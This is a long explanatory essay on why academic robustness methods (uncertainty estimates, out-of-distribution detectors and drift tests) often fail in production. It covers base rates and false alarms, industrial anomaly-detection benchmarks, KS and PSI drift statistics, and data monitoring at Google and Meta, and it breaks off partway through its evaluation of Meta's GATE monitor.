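# Why academic robustness methods often fail to survive the move into production systems

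## What the methods do and what production asks of them

A machine-learning model learns patterns from training data and applies them to new inputs. It can fail without any sign. A classifier whose training photographs show only cats and dogs will label a fox as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers have built many methods to catch such failures, commonly and loosely called "robustness methods". They work either by estimating how likely a prediction is to be wrong or by detecting that incoming data no longer resemble the training data. These methods only give a warning, and work on models that stay accurate on unfamiliar data is a separate field.

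The use of uncertainty quantification in practice "remains limited", according to Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) in *probly*, a paper on a software package and benchmark for such methods. They blame much of this on scattered code and the lack of a shared way to evaluate methods. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't cover methods that reach a production system (a deployed system whose outputs affect real users or decisions) and whose alarms people then start ignoring. A full explanation has to cover both why a method that works in a paper may be missing from the deployed product and why people may ignore it when it is there.

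### Three families of method

An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely a prediction is to be wrong. An image classifier might output "dog" with 97% confidence for a sharp photograph and 55% for a blurred one, and a user could accept the first answer and check the second. Most neural-network classifiers already produce such a number, because their last step turns internal scores into probabilities that add up to one. More elaborate methods measure disagreement among several predictions. An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and the more their answers differ, the higher the estimated uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of answers from one network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. Both methods need several times as much computing per prediction.

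An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input by how unlike the training data it is, and the system treats the input as foreign if the score reaches a threshold (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, in the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). For the cat-and-dog classifier, a good detector would give the fox a high score. The score may come from an uncertainty estimate, in which case the two families overlap, or from a separate model of how common such inputs were in training. Inputs just outside the training data are hard to flag. Those far from it are usually easy, but detectors still make some errors. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then tested it on pictures of clothing. The scores separated the two sets well, but some clothing received very low uncertainty and some malformed digits received high uncertainty.

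A drift detector compares recent batches of data with a reference set and raises an alarm when they differ. An online lender might compare the ages of this week's applicants with the ages in its training data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common tool for this, finds the largest gap between the two cumulative age curves and computes how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. Drift can occur even when no single applicant is unusual, as when the training data covered all ages but everyone in the new batch is 25. Other drift detectors track the model's error rate, which requires knowing the true outcomes.

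### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. Researchers classify shifts by which probabilities involving the inputs (X) and the outcome to predict (Y) change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them. The cartoons look very different from the training photographs, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

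*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) strictly defines label shift as a change in how common each outcome is, P(Y), while each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. During a flu epidemic, for example, far more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms. A diagnostic model trained on data from a quiet year will then give a feverish patient too low a probability of flu.

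Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) itself, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Card fraud is the standard example. Thieves learn to imitate ordinary purchases, so a pattern that used to indicate a legitimate purchase no longer does.

The distinction between kinds of shift matters because a detector that reads only inputs can't detect them all. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected artificial drift into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free monitors caught covariate shift in every monitoring window. It never caught concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, which no input monitor could detect. Detectors can also raise unnecessary alarms, because many shifts don't harm the model. Such an alarm is statistically correct but useless to the person who gets it.

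Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that a detector that tracks error rates cannot always distinguish a broken data feed from real drift. Retraining is a sensible response to real drift, but after a broken feed it trains the model on faulty data.

### Calibration, AUROC and the threshold

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An evaluator cannot measure this from a single prediction, and has to group many predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

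Good calibration does not guarantee useful confidence estimates. As Valdenegro-Toro notes, a model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its errors. Calibration also tends to worsen under shift. When Valdenegro-Toro repeated a well-known 2019 experiment that tests models on increasingly corrupted images, calibration error grew with the corruption for several uncertainty methods, so the estimates got worse where a user would most need them. Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve drift detection either. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* compared five uncertainty methods as inputs to a drift detector on seven real datasets. The best-calibrated method had no notable advantage, and the most basic one was competitive.

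Papers on detectors usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.97 in the digits-and-clothing experiment, but harder tests give lower figures. Hofman and colleagues tested more than twenty methods on a network that classifies everyday photographs, using unfamiliar images that closely resembled the familiar ones. The best method reached about 0.81, against 0.78 for the unmodified network.

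AUROC summarizes the ranking of cases over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. Lowering the threshold catches more abnormal cases and also flags more normal ones, so each threshold has its own detection rate (the share of abnormal cases that raise an alarm) and false positive rate (the share of normal cases that do). Some papers therefore also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of abnormal cases, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

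### Why rare events produce false alarms

Whoever receives the alarms cares mostly about precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Medical papers call it positive predictive value. It depends on the detector's two rates and also on the base rate, the share of inputs that really are abnormal:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

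Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs a day and 1 in 1,000 is abnormal. Its detector catches 95% of abnormal inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. Each day it catches 95 of the 100 abnormal inputs and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones. Staff therefore get 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are correct, a precision of about 1.9%. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff need about 53 eight-hour shifts a day to check them all.

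The same detector would look excellent in a paper that tested it on equal numbers of normal and abnormal cases. Its precision would be 95%, and its AUROC would be about 0.99 if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width. Such balanced test sets are common. Hofman and colleagues, for example, cut the larger of their two sets down to the size of the smaller. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so balancing the test set doesn't systematically change it. For the same reason, a high AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms will accompany each correct one in service. For half the alarms in the example to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%.

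The formula is textbook probability, but measurements of its effect on real data are scarce, because false alarms are hard to count when nobody has the true answers. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a setting where they could count them. Their detector was a simple rule that scanned stock-index futures prices for sudden moves and inferred that an official economic announcement had just come out. Official calendars supplied the truth. They ran the rule on three sets of candidate dates:

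| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| The US Federal Reserve's meeting calendar | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 81.7% |

Validating the rule on the Federal Reserve dates and the first Fridays would have suggested a precision of 95.5% on the remaining dates, but the actual precision was 18.3%. This was one crude rule on one financial instrument, with a false positive rate of about 36%, so the size of the drop won't generalize to other detectors, but the reason for it will. When every candidate is a real event, there are no false positives to count, so the results don't reveal even a terrible false positive rate.

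The base rate can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, its ensemble would have a precision of about 13%, compared with 57% for a single detector, because the ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times higher.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. If a miss could kill someone and a check takes seconds, 53 false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable. An AUROC isn't enough to decide whether they are. That depends on the base rate, the burden of a check and the harm from a miss, all of which depend on where the detector will run.

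### From the test set to live traffic

A typical paper compares a fixed reference set with a fixed test set once, with known labels and no deadline. Production differs on each of these points.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, observes that research mostly evaluates drift detectors with single tests on synthetic shifts, whereas a monitoring system repeats its tests over time and across many features, so even a small false positive rate produces frequent alarms. According to *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), failures often affect only a small part of the inputs and don't show in overall figures. A team that monitors subgroups separately to catch these failures runs many more tests, which leads to more false alarms.

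Label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome needed to check it. For card fraud it is days or weeks, until customers report charges they didn't make, and in clinical prediction it can be months or years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how this delay affects a monitor that tracks a model's precision. The monitor fired soon after a simulated decline began when labels were instant, several steps later when they were delayed by a week, and never within the simulated period when delays were realistic for mental-health outcomes. The label-free monitors in the same simulation gave no reliable signal either, while the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

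One way to get around the delay is to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model averages 90% confidence on this week's inputs, it is probably right about 90% of the time. Solozobov points out that this is circular. The estimate depends on calibration, which concept drift damages, so it tends to be too high just when there is reason to worry.

Production systems also have a latency budget, the longest time they may take to answer, which engineers usually set for the slowest 1% of requests. A method that runs a model ten times may be practical overnight on a test set but too slow when a user is waiting. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), deployed language-model agents tend to use signals that take little compute, such as the model's stated confidence, and leave methods that need many samples to offline evaluation.

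Finally, somebody has to respond when a monitor detects drift. Research on drift detection has concentrated on whether a change occurred, and Sadeghian and colleagues say it does not address what to do next. An operator can retrain the model, alert a colleague and wait, or go back to an earlier version, and each option has drawbacks. Alarms themselves take almost no effort to produce. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found in their review of monitoring practice, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, that software mostly handles detection and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating faults. Systems can therefore produce more alarms than people have time to investigate. The usual result is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many false or unhelpful alarms start to ignore them or switch them off.

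Alert fatigue is older than modern machine learning. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley used "disuse" to describe operators neglecting automation. They named false alarms as a common cause, and traced many false alarms to designers who set the balance between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

### Four outcomes

A published method can end up never adopted, adopted and ignored, adopted and weakened or disabled, or adopted and kept.

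Teams leave few records of the methods they don't adopt, and not adopting them may be reasonable. When Sadeghian and colleagues compared response policies on 13 data streams, the policies that retrained heavily did best where retraining took few resources. A team that can retrain with few resources may lose little by going without a more careful alarm system.

An ignored detector still runs and raises alarms, but nobody acts on them. This may be the most dangerous of the four outcomes, because the detector still counts as a safeguard in documents and audits. People weaken or disable a detector deliberately, by raising its threshold, delaying the alarm's effect, restricting it to certain inputs or turning it off. A kept detector still runs, and its output changes what people or software do. Determining whether it also improves results requires a comparison with what would have happened without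 it.

What happens to an alarm is evidence about academic methods only if the alarm uses one. Simple threshold checks are among the most prominent detection techniques in the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed. When staff mute a threshold alarm, that is good evidence about how people treat false alarms but weak evidence about ensembles or OOD detectors.

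## Factory inspection: detectors that score 99.9% on the benchmark

An OOD detector usually screens inputs for another model, but in factory inspection it often performs the whole inspection. Manufacturers have many photographs of good parts and few of defective ones, because defects are rare and new kinds keep appearing. Researchers therefore train a detector on good parts alone to flag any part that looks different, a task they call anomaly detection. This task is a good test of academic methods because an inspector can check a flagged part immediately and some companies have published images from their own operations.

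### How PatchCore finds a defect

Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, which is still among the leading methods. It works in four steps, for which *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives typical numbers:

1. An image network, already trained on everyday photographs, processes each photograph of a good part. For each of 784 small patches it produces a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch's appearance. The network itself never changes.
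2. PatchCore stores the vectors in a memory bank. For 200 to 300 photographs, that comes to about 200,000 vectors.
3. It thins out the bank, keeping a subset such that every discarded vector still has a close neighbour there.
4. For a new part, it measures the average distance from each patch's vector to its nine nearest neighbours in the bank. The largest of the 784 results is the part's anomaly score, and a map of all of them shows where the suspected defect is.

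PatchCore's score depends on the single oddest patch in an image, so it can catch a small scratch on an otherwise perfect part but may also reject a good part because of one stray shadow.

### From the benchmark to production images

Most papers in this field report results on MVTec AD, a dataset MVTec Software published in 2019. According to *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023), the dataset has 5,354 images in 15 categories, such as bottles, screws and leather, and all 3,629 training images show items without defects. PatchCore has an AUROC of 99.6% on the dataset, and a newer model, GLASS, reaches 99.9%.

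In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo and at Intel tested eleven models on nine other datasets. Four of their seven metrics score whole images, and three measure how well a model locates the defect. The most practical is "presorted good at 2%", or PG2. To compute it, they set the detector's threshold so that it misses 2% of defective parts, then measure the share of good parts that pass. The remaining good parts would go to a human inspector.

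The main comparison covered eight of the models. The table shows the results for PatchCore and GLASS, and the best PG2 that any of the eight achieved.

| Dataset | Origin of defects | PatchCore AUROC / PG2 | GLASS AUROC / PG2 | Best PG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTAD (three industrial products) | Real | 95.5 / 67.3 | 90.9 / 45.5 | 71.5 |
| SensumSODF (pills) | Real | 93.2 / 45.0 | 95.5 / 54.7 | 54.7 |
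| MPDD (metal parts) | Real | 94.9 / 66.1 | 90.1 / 60.8 | 82.8 |
| VIADUCT (12 categories) | Real or modelled on real ones | 86.5 / 49.6 | 76.9 / 33.8 | 53.5 |
| VAD (one Valeo product) | Real | 88.0 / 16.5 | 79.2 / 10.3 | 27.6 |
| Real-IAD (8 categories) | Laboratory | 91.4 / 39.0 | 88.8 / 30.7 | 46.3 |
| VisA (12 categories) | Laboratory | 90.3 / 56.3 | 94.2 / 59.5 | 67.4 |
| MVTec LOCO (5 categories) | Laboratory | 84.2 / 23.7 | 80.7 / 27.4 | 30.4 |

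PatchCore has the lower score on MVTec AD but the higher AUROC on six of these eight datasets. The PG2 column is less encouraging. On VAD, PatchCore has an AUROC of 88%, but a factory using it would have to send 83.5% of its good parts to an inspector to miss only 2% of defects. Even the best model on that dataset would send 72%.

A model can also be good at detecting defective images but poor at locating the defects. On the pills, a model called CSFlow had an image-level AUROC of 91.2% but an AUPRO of only 29.6%. AUPRO measures how much of each defective region the model's map covers at low false positive rates. An inspector using this model would often be correctly alerted to a defective pill but shown the wrong place on it.

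Laboratory-made defects were not always easier to detect. MVTec LOCO, for example, is hard because many of its defects are logical, such as a missing component. Every patch of such a part may look normal, so a patch-based detector has little to flag.

The team tested the detectors only on recorded images and did not follow one in a working factory. It claims that new methods often fail in production, but its evidence is this benchmark. The main comparison also leaves out MVTec AD, so some of the fall from 99.9% may come from the team's stricter test protocol rather than the images.

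### What the benchmark hid

*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (2022) lists overly consistent lighting and closely aligned objects among MVTec AD's weaknesses. To test detectors under less uniform conditions, Baitieva's team added blur, noise, shadows, small rotations and similar changes to test images from three datasets. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and RD4AD's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is no better than chance.

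These artificial changes may be harsher than what a factory sees. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) notes that real production lines tend to change gradually, as tools wear and materials vary. On photographs of aero-engine blades with real changes in lighting, background and camera angle, a model built to handle such shifts lost only three points (84.8% to 81.8%), but GLASS fell from 72.7% to 55.6%. Baitieva and colleagues attribute the weakness to the basic design of these models, which look for small deviations from the training images and so can react to a new shadow. They add that most of the models could therefore serve as drift detectors. A factory using one model for both jobs would still need a way to tell a failing lamp from a scratched part.

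The benchmark's training images are also reliably free of defects. Human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain defect types, so a real collection of "good" parts will contain some bad ones. When the team replaced 16% of the training images with defective ones, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 89.2% to 84.7%, and the newer SimpleNet's fell from 80.4% to 68.8%.

Some of the difference comes from how researchers run their tests. MVTec AD has no separate validation set, and many authors decide when to stop training by looking at test results. On VAD, SimpleNet reached 68.4% after a fixed 160 rounds of training but 82.5% when the team stopped it after 12, a point they chose using a separate validation set that included defective parts. A new production line may have no defective parts for this. Other authors crop images to the centre, which removes false alarms near the edges but also hides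 any defects there.

Memory and computation also limit these detectors. Small defects can disappear at the standard 256 × 256 pixels. Doubling the width and height raised PatchCore's average PG2 from 40.9% to 60.0% on three datasets, although some other models got worse. But on the larger datasets the images no longer fitted into the graphics card's memory, so the team had to train PatchCore on a quarter of them. *LUMIN* (2026) explains that the work of thinning the memory bank grows with the square of the number of patches. Doubling both dimensions quadruples the patches, so it multiplies that work by about 16.

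Baitieva's team didn't measure speed. They left out diffusion models, a family of image generators, as too slow for production, and EfficientAD, a model built to answer within milliseconds, because of a patent. However, *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, designed for a pharmaceutical line, that runs within the 500 milliseconds available for each image capture.

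MVTec's own researchers have since concluded that the old benchmark is too easy. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) note in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that leading models often differ by less than one percentage point on the old one. Their replacement includes transparent objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting, and leading methods average below 60% AUPRO on it.

### Whether OOD detectors measure the right thing

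Benchmarks for general OOD detection have the same problem. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detectors built on CLIP, a model that links images with text. Their AUROCs were between 90% and 95% on the usual test sets, but between 51% and 56% on satellite images, where the task was to detect unfamiliar types of building or land use. CLIP's accuracy at classifying the familiar types was only about 40% at best, so part of the drop probably reflects CLIP's weakness on satellite images.

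A harder benchmark would at least reveal such failures, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem lies in what detectors based on a trained classifier measure. Some measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart, so an unfamiliar object can produce ordinary features and a confident answer. In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A feature-distance detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, because the network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs.

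Their key experiment estimated how much of the error no detector could remove. They trained a linear classifier on features from large image networks to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, giving it labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. On the hardest sets, its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect, even with the largest network.

Actual detectors did considerably worse, in large part because they give weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised one detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the features that helped it detect one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. Detectors based on confidence, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

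Li and colleagues also reject the standard remedies. Ensembles measure disagreement caused by limited data, so with enough training data their members will agree even on unfamiliar inputs. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble the inputs that turn up later. Training a network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers lowered its accuracy by more than ten points on altered images of familiar objects, which it should have classified correctly.

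The best counter-evidence comes from a test of whether detectors merely pick out the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that a detector based only on the classifier's confidence largely does this. It separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 67.7%. At least one detector, GRAM, responds to unfamiliarity and not just to difficulty. It uses statistics from many layers of the network, and it scored 89.7% in both cases and was no better than chance at spotting misclassifications.

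This answers the objection about confidence better than the one about features. No detector can use information that the network has discarded. But the "irreducible" error in Li and colleagues' experiment is an estimate from a linear classifier. A more flexible method, or one that also uses earlier layers as GRAM does, might reduce it. Their argument seems right about what these scores measure, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless.

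It doesn't apply directly to PatchCore, whose features come from a network that never trained on the inspected parts. But there is a similar mismatch, because PatchCore measures distance from good examples, while the factory needs to identify defective parts. The two nearly coincide when the camera, lighting and position are fixed, which is probably why PatchCore does so well on MVTec AD.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

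Krumpl and colleagues also found that a detector's performance depends on how engineers trained the underlying model. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The versions all had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, but with different training recipes.

More accurate classifiers supported better OOD detection only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the standard recipe. Above that, detection got slightly worse on average as accuracy rose, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. The trend is weak (a rank correlation of −0.08), but it averages over large differences between detectors. The pairing of model and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

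This seems to be because researchers developed many detectors on the standard training recipe. ReAct, for example, clips unusually strong signals inside the network. Newer recipes, such as blending pairs of training images, change those signals, and ReAct then loses much of its advantage. GRAM depends less on signal strength and lost only 1.7 points on average relative to the standard recipe.

A team that retrains often can therefore ship an upgrade that makes the classifier more accurate and its detector worse, and the usual accuracy tests won't show the decline. The team should retest the detector, and probably reset its threshold, whenever the training recipe changes. Retraining more commonly repeats the same recipe on newer data. The study doesn't say how much detection varies in that case, and the effect may well be smaller.

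### What a benchmark score predicts about deployment

A high score on MVTec AD is evidence that a method can find visible defects when it has a few hundred clean photographs of the same object in the same position, but it is much weaker evidence that the method will work in other conditions. In *Kaputt*, Höfer, Henning and colleagues (2025) tested PatchCore on images of products in Amazon's logistics operations, where items lie in random positions and most appear only a few times. With one to three reference images per product, PatchCore's AUROC was 54.7%. It flagged new poses and changed packaging as damage.

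An ordinary classifier trained on roughly 25,000 labelled defects reached 94.3% on the same test, so a company with that many labels may have good reason to skip anomaly detection. A similar classifier scored 74.4% when defects made up only 1% of the training images. Labels also helped less in Baitieva's study, where two methods trained on 1,000 defective images from VAD did about as well as PatchCore did with none.

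A benchmark score also doesn't reliably show which method to choose. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, tested 19 detectors on images of reflective metal parts inspected at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They divided the images into three groups by colour and scored each detector from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines precision and detection rate. One detector, CFlow, scored 0.86 on the first group and 0.17 on the second. Converting the images to greyscale lowered its score by 0.44 on the first group and raised it by 0.56 on the second. No detector was best in every test, though the exact figures are uncertain because each test set had only 10 to 21 defective parts.

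The laboratory put anomaly detection into use anyway, in a limited role. Its inspectors used to look through photographs and record defects in a spreadsheet. They now have a tool that shows a detector's map of suspicious areas, which they can accept, adjust or reject, and they make the final decision on each part. By August 2026 the tool was in initial operational testing, and the team had not yet measured whether it made inspection faster or more consistent.

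## Drift tests run every day: experience at Google and Meta

A factory's detector judges one part at a time, while companies that rank posts or score loan applicants more often use drift detectors, which may check every input feature (a column of the data table, such as an applicant's age) once a day. Two standard tools are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test and the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. The KS test raises too many alarms when batches are very large, and the PSI does so when they are small.

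### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

In the earlier example of an online lender, the KS test computes, for every age, the share of the training set and the share of this week's applicants who are that age or younger. If 50% of the training set and 58% of this week's applicants are 40 or younger, the gap between the shares at age 40 is 0.08. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap across all ages.

Two samples from the same population will always differ a little, so the test allows for the gap that chance could produce. With n rows in one set and m in the other, it raises an alarm at the 5% level when

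$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

The "5% level" means that if nothing has changed, chance alone will push D over the threshold about 5% of the time.

With 200 rows on each side, the threshold is about 0.14, so a gap of 0.08 raises no alarm. With a million rows on each side, it is about 0.002. The lender would then get an alarm if 50% of the training set and 50.2% of this week's applicants were 40 or younger. The two populations probably differ, but no lender would retrain a model over such a small gap. Real populations rarely match to the third decimal place from one week to the next, so with enough data the test raises an alarm almost every time.

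### The population stability index

To compute the PSI, the lender divides the ages in its reference set into bins, often ten, so that each holds 10% of the people. It then finds the share of the new batch that falls into each bin. If bin i has share p in the reference set and share q in the new batch, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose one bin grows from 10% to 15%, another shrinks from 10% to 5%, and the rest stay the same. The growing bin adds 0.020 and the shrinking one 0.035, so the PSI is 0.055.

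By the usual rules of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 means little shift, and one above 0.25 means a significant shift that requires action. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these cut-offs without considering how often they produce false alarms or misses. Many monitoring systems use a single threshold of 0.2.

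The PSI that chance alone produces is easy to approximate. When the two shares are close, ln(q/p) is roughly (q − p)/p, so each term is roughly (q − p)²/p. With N rows in the new batch and M in the reference set, chance makes (q − p)² equal to p(1 − p)(1/N + 1/M) on average. Dividing by p and adding up over B bins gives

$$\text{average PSI without drift} \approx (B-1)\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

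When nothing has changed, the average PSI for a feature with ten bins and a batch of 50 rows, compared against a very large reference set, is 9/50, or 0.18. That is just below the alarm threshold. With 10,000 rows on each side, the average is only 0.0018, so a PSI near 0.2 almost certainly reflects a real change.

According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), fixed PSI cut-offs lead banks to rebuild their credit models too often when samples are small and not often enough when samples are large. The paper proposes a different measure, with critical values that depend on the sample size and the number of bins, and lets a bank set how much shift it will tolerate. The tolerance is essential because a threshold that depended on sample size alone would bring back the KS test's problem with large batches.

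### Two hundred tests a day

Suppose a model has 200 features and a monitor tests each one daily at the 5% level. Even without drift, the monitor will raise an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day. If the features are independent, the chance of a day with no alarms is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, which works out to one such day every 78 years on average. If the features are correlated, the average is still ten a day, but the alarms come in bursts because one chance fluctuation can push dozens of related features over the threshold.

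The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 200 features then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. That still allows one or two days with a false alarm each month. To keep the chance at 5% for a whole month, the team would have to divide by 6,000.

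The correction makes each test less sensitive. With 200 rows on each side, correcting for 200 tests raises the KS threshold from 0.14 to 0.21, so the lender could miss a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of applicants aged 40 or younger. With a million rows on each side, the threshold rises only from 0.0019 to 0.0030. The correction hardly helps at that scale, because it removes alarms caused by chance, and most alarms come from real but trivial differences.

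### Google chooses a distance

Google's engineers ran into this problem in the system that checks data for the company's machine-learning models. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Breck, Zinkevich and colleagues (2019) argue against statistical tests for this purpose because on large datasets such tests react to tiny differences. The engineers chose the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in the share of any single value. If one phone model goes from 40% to 43% of a "device" column and no other value changes by more, the distance is 0.03. An engineer can set a threshold for this without knowing statistics, and the alarm shows which value changed.

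Like Google's measure, the KS statistic is a largest gap, but between cumulative curves, so the more important difference is the threshold. A person sets Google's threshold according to how much change seems worth knowing about, and it stays the same however much data arrives. This fixed threshold has the same weakness as the PSI on small batches, but those are rarely a problem for Google.

Google still offers this distance, L-infinity, to its customers. Google Cloud's *The ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function* documents a tool that looks for differences between training data and live data. For categorical features, the tool uses L-infinity by default, with a threshold of 0.3. One value's share therefore has to change by more than 30 percentage points before the tool flags it, and a team that never adjusts the default won't be alerted to smaller changes.

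The Google paper is evidence that experienced engineers considered a textbook method and decided against it. It does not document staff switching off a KS test because of its alarms. Meta's engineers did silence an alarm, but it was much simpler than a KS test.

### Meta's silenced alarms

Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues describe a data monitor called GATE at "a large tech company" in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023). Their preprint, *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), identifies the company as Meta and the models as Instagram's.

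Meta retrains such models every few hours or days on the newest data. The data have tens of thousands of features, and software bugs almost always corrupt some of them. Most of this corruption does little harm, because a model can usually tolerate the loss of an unimportant feature, but serious corruption can do lasting damage. If a new version of the app breaks the sound, for example, the model retrains on faulty audio features, and its predictions get worse again once engineers fix the sound. A monitor can prevent this by blocking the retrained model, but each false alarm leaves an outdated model in service.

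Meta first encouraged its engineers to set alarms on completeness, the share of a feature's values that aren't missing. If a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%, the engineer on call got a notification. Too many of the alarms were false, and engineers silenced them. Some got better precision by tuning the thresholds by hand, but this took months, and the best threshold varied a lot between datasets. Eventually they abandoned the method.

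This is a clear case of alert fatigue, but the alerts came from completeness alarms, which set a fixed limit on the count of missing values, and not from an academic drift detector.

The team tried academic methods, including the KS test, in early versions of its replacement, but the KS test also produced many false positives. Shankar and colleagues explain that the test considers only the largest gap, so it can react strongly when 1% of a feature's rows become outliers, even if the model performs almost as well as before. In the textbook test, 1% of the rows can move the cumulative curve by at most 0.01, but a shift of that size is about five times the threshold for a million rows and would still trigger an alarm. Meta's version seems to have compared the feature's values at each of 99 percentiles instead of the cumulative shares, which would make it even more sensitive to outliers. Its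 poor results are therefore partly evidence about this variant.

Tests based on the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures the whole area between the two curves, did much better. But they became impractical above roughly 10,000 features, because the team computed their significance by reshuffling the data many times. Some of Meta's datasets have hundreds of thousands of features.

### How GATE works

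GATE doesn't test each feature separately. It asks whether groups of related features look unusual compared with many earlier days:

1. For each day and feature, it computes six summary statistics: completeness, mean, standard deviation, number of distinct values, share of the most common value, and the Wasserstein-1 distance from the previous day.
2. It converts each statistic into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from its recent average.
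3. It groups features whose statistics tend to move together and averages the sizes of the z-scores within each group. Data scientists often create near-duplicates, such as whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, and a separate test on each would turn one fluctuation into several alarms.
4. It compares the day's list of group averages with those of earlier days that had no known failure. If even the most similar of those days are far away, it raises an alarm.

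Step 4 is meant to handle weekly patterns. A monitor that compares Monday only with Sunday will flag a difference every week, but GATE can match Monday with earlier Mondays. An engineer can also look inside the most unusual group to see which features changed. In one incident, a model's performance had dropped and nobody had found the cause after several days. The model had more than 10,000 features, most of which had at least one abnormal statistic. GATE's most unusual group contained many audio features, which pointed to a bug in the audio.

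### How much better GATE was

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two models that predict whether someone will click on recommended media. They had about a month of data and at least 20,000 features for each model. They counted a day as a failure if the model's error or miscalibration rose past a set limit, or if the click rate fell past its own limit, and they repeated the test with stricter limits. They then compared methods by their precision at the threshold that catches 90% of failures.

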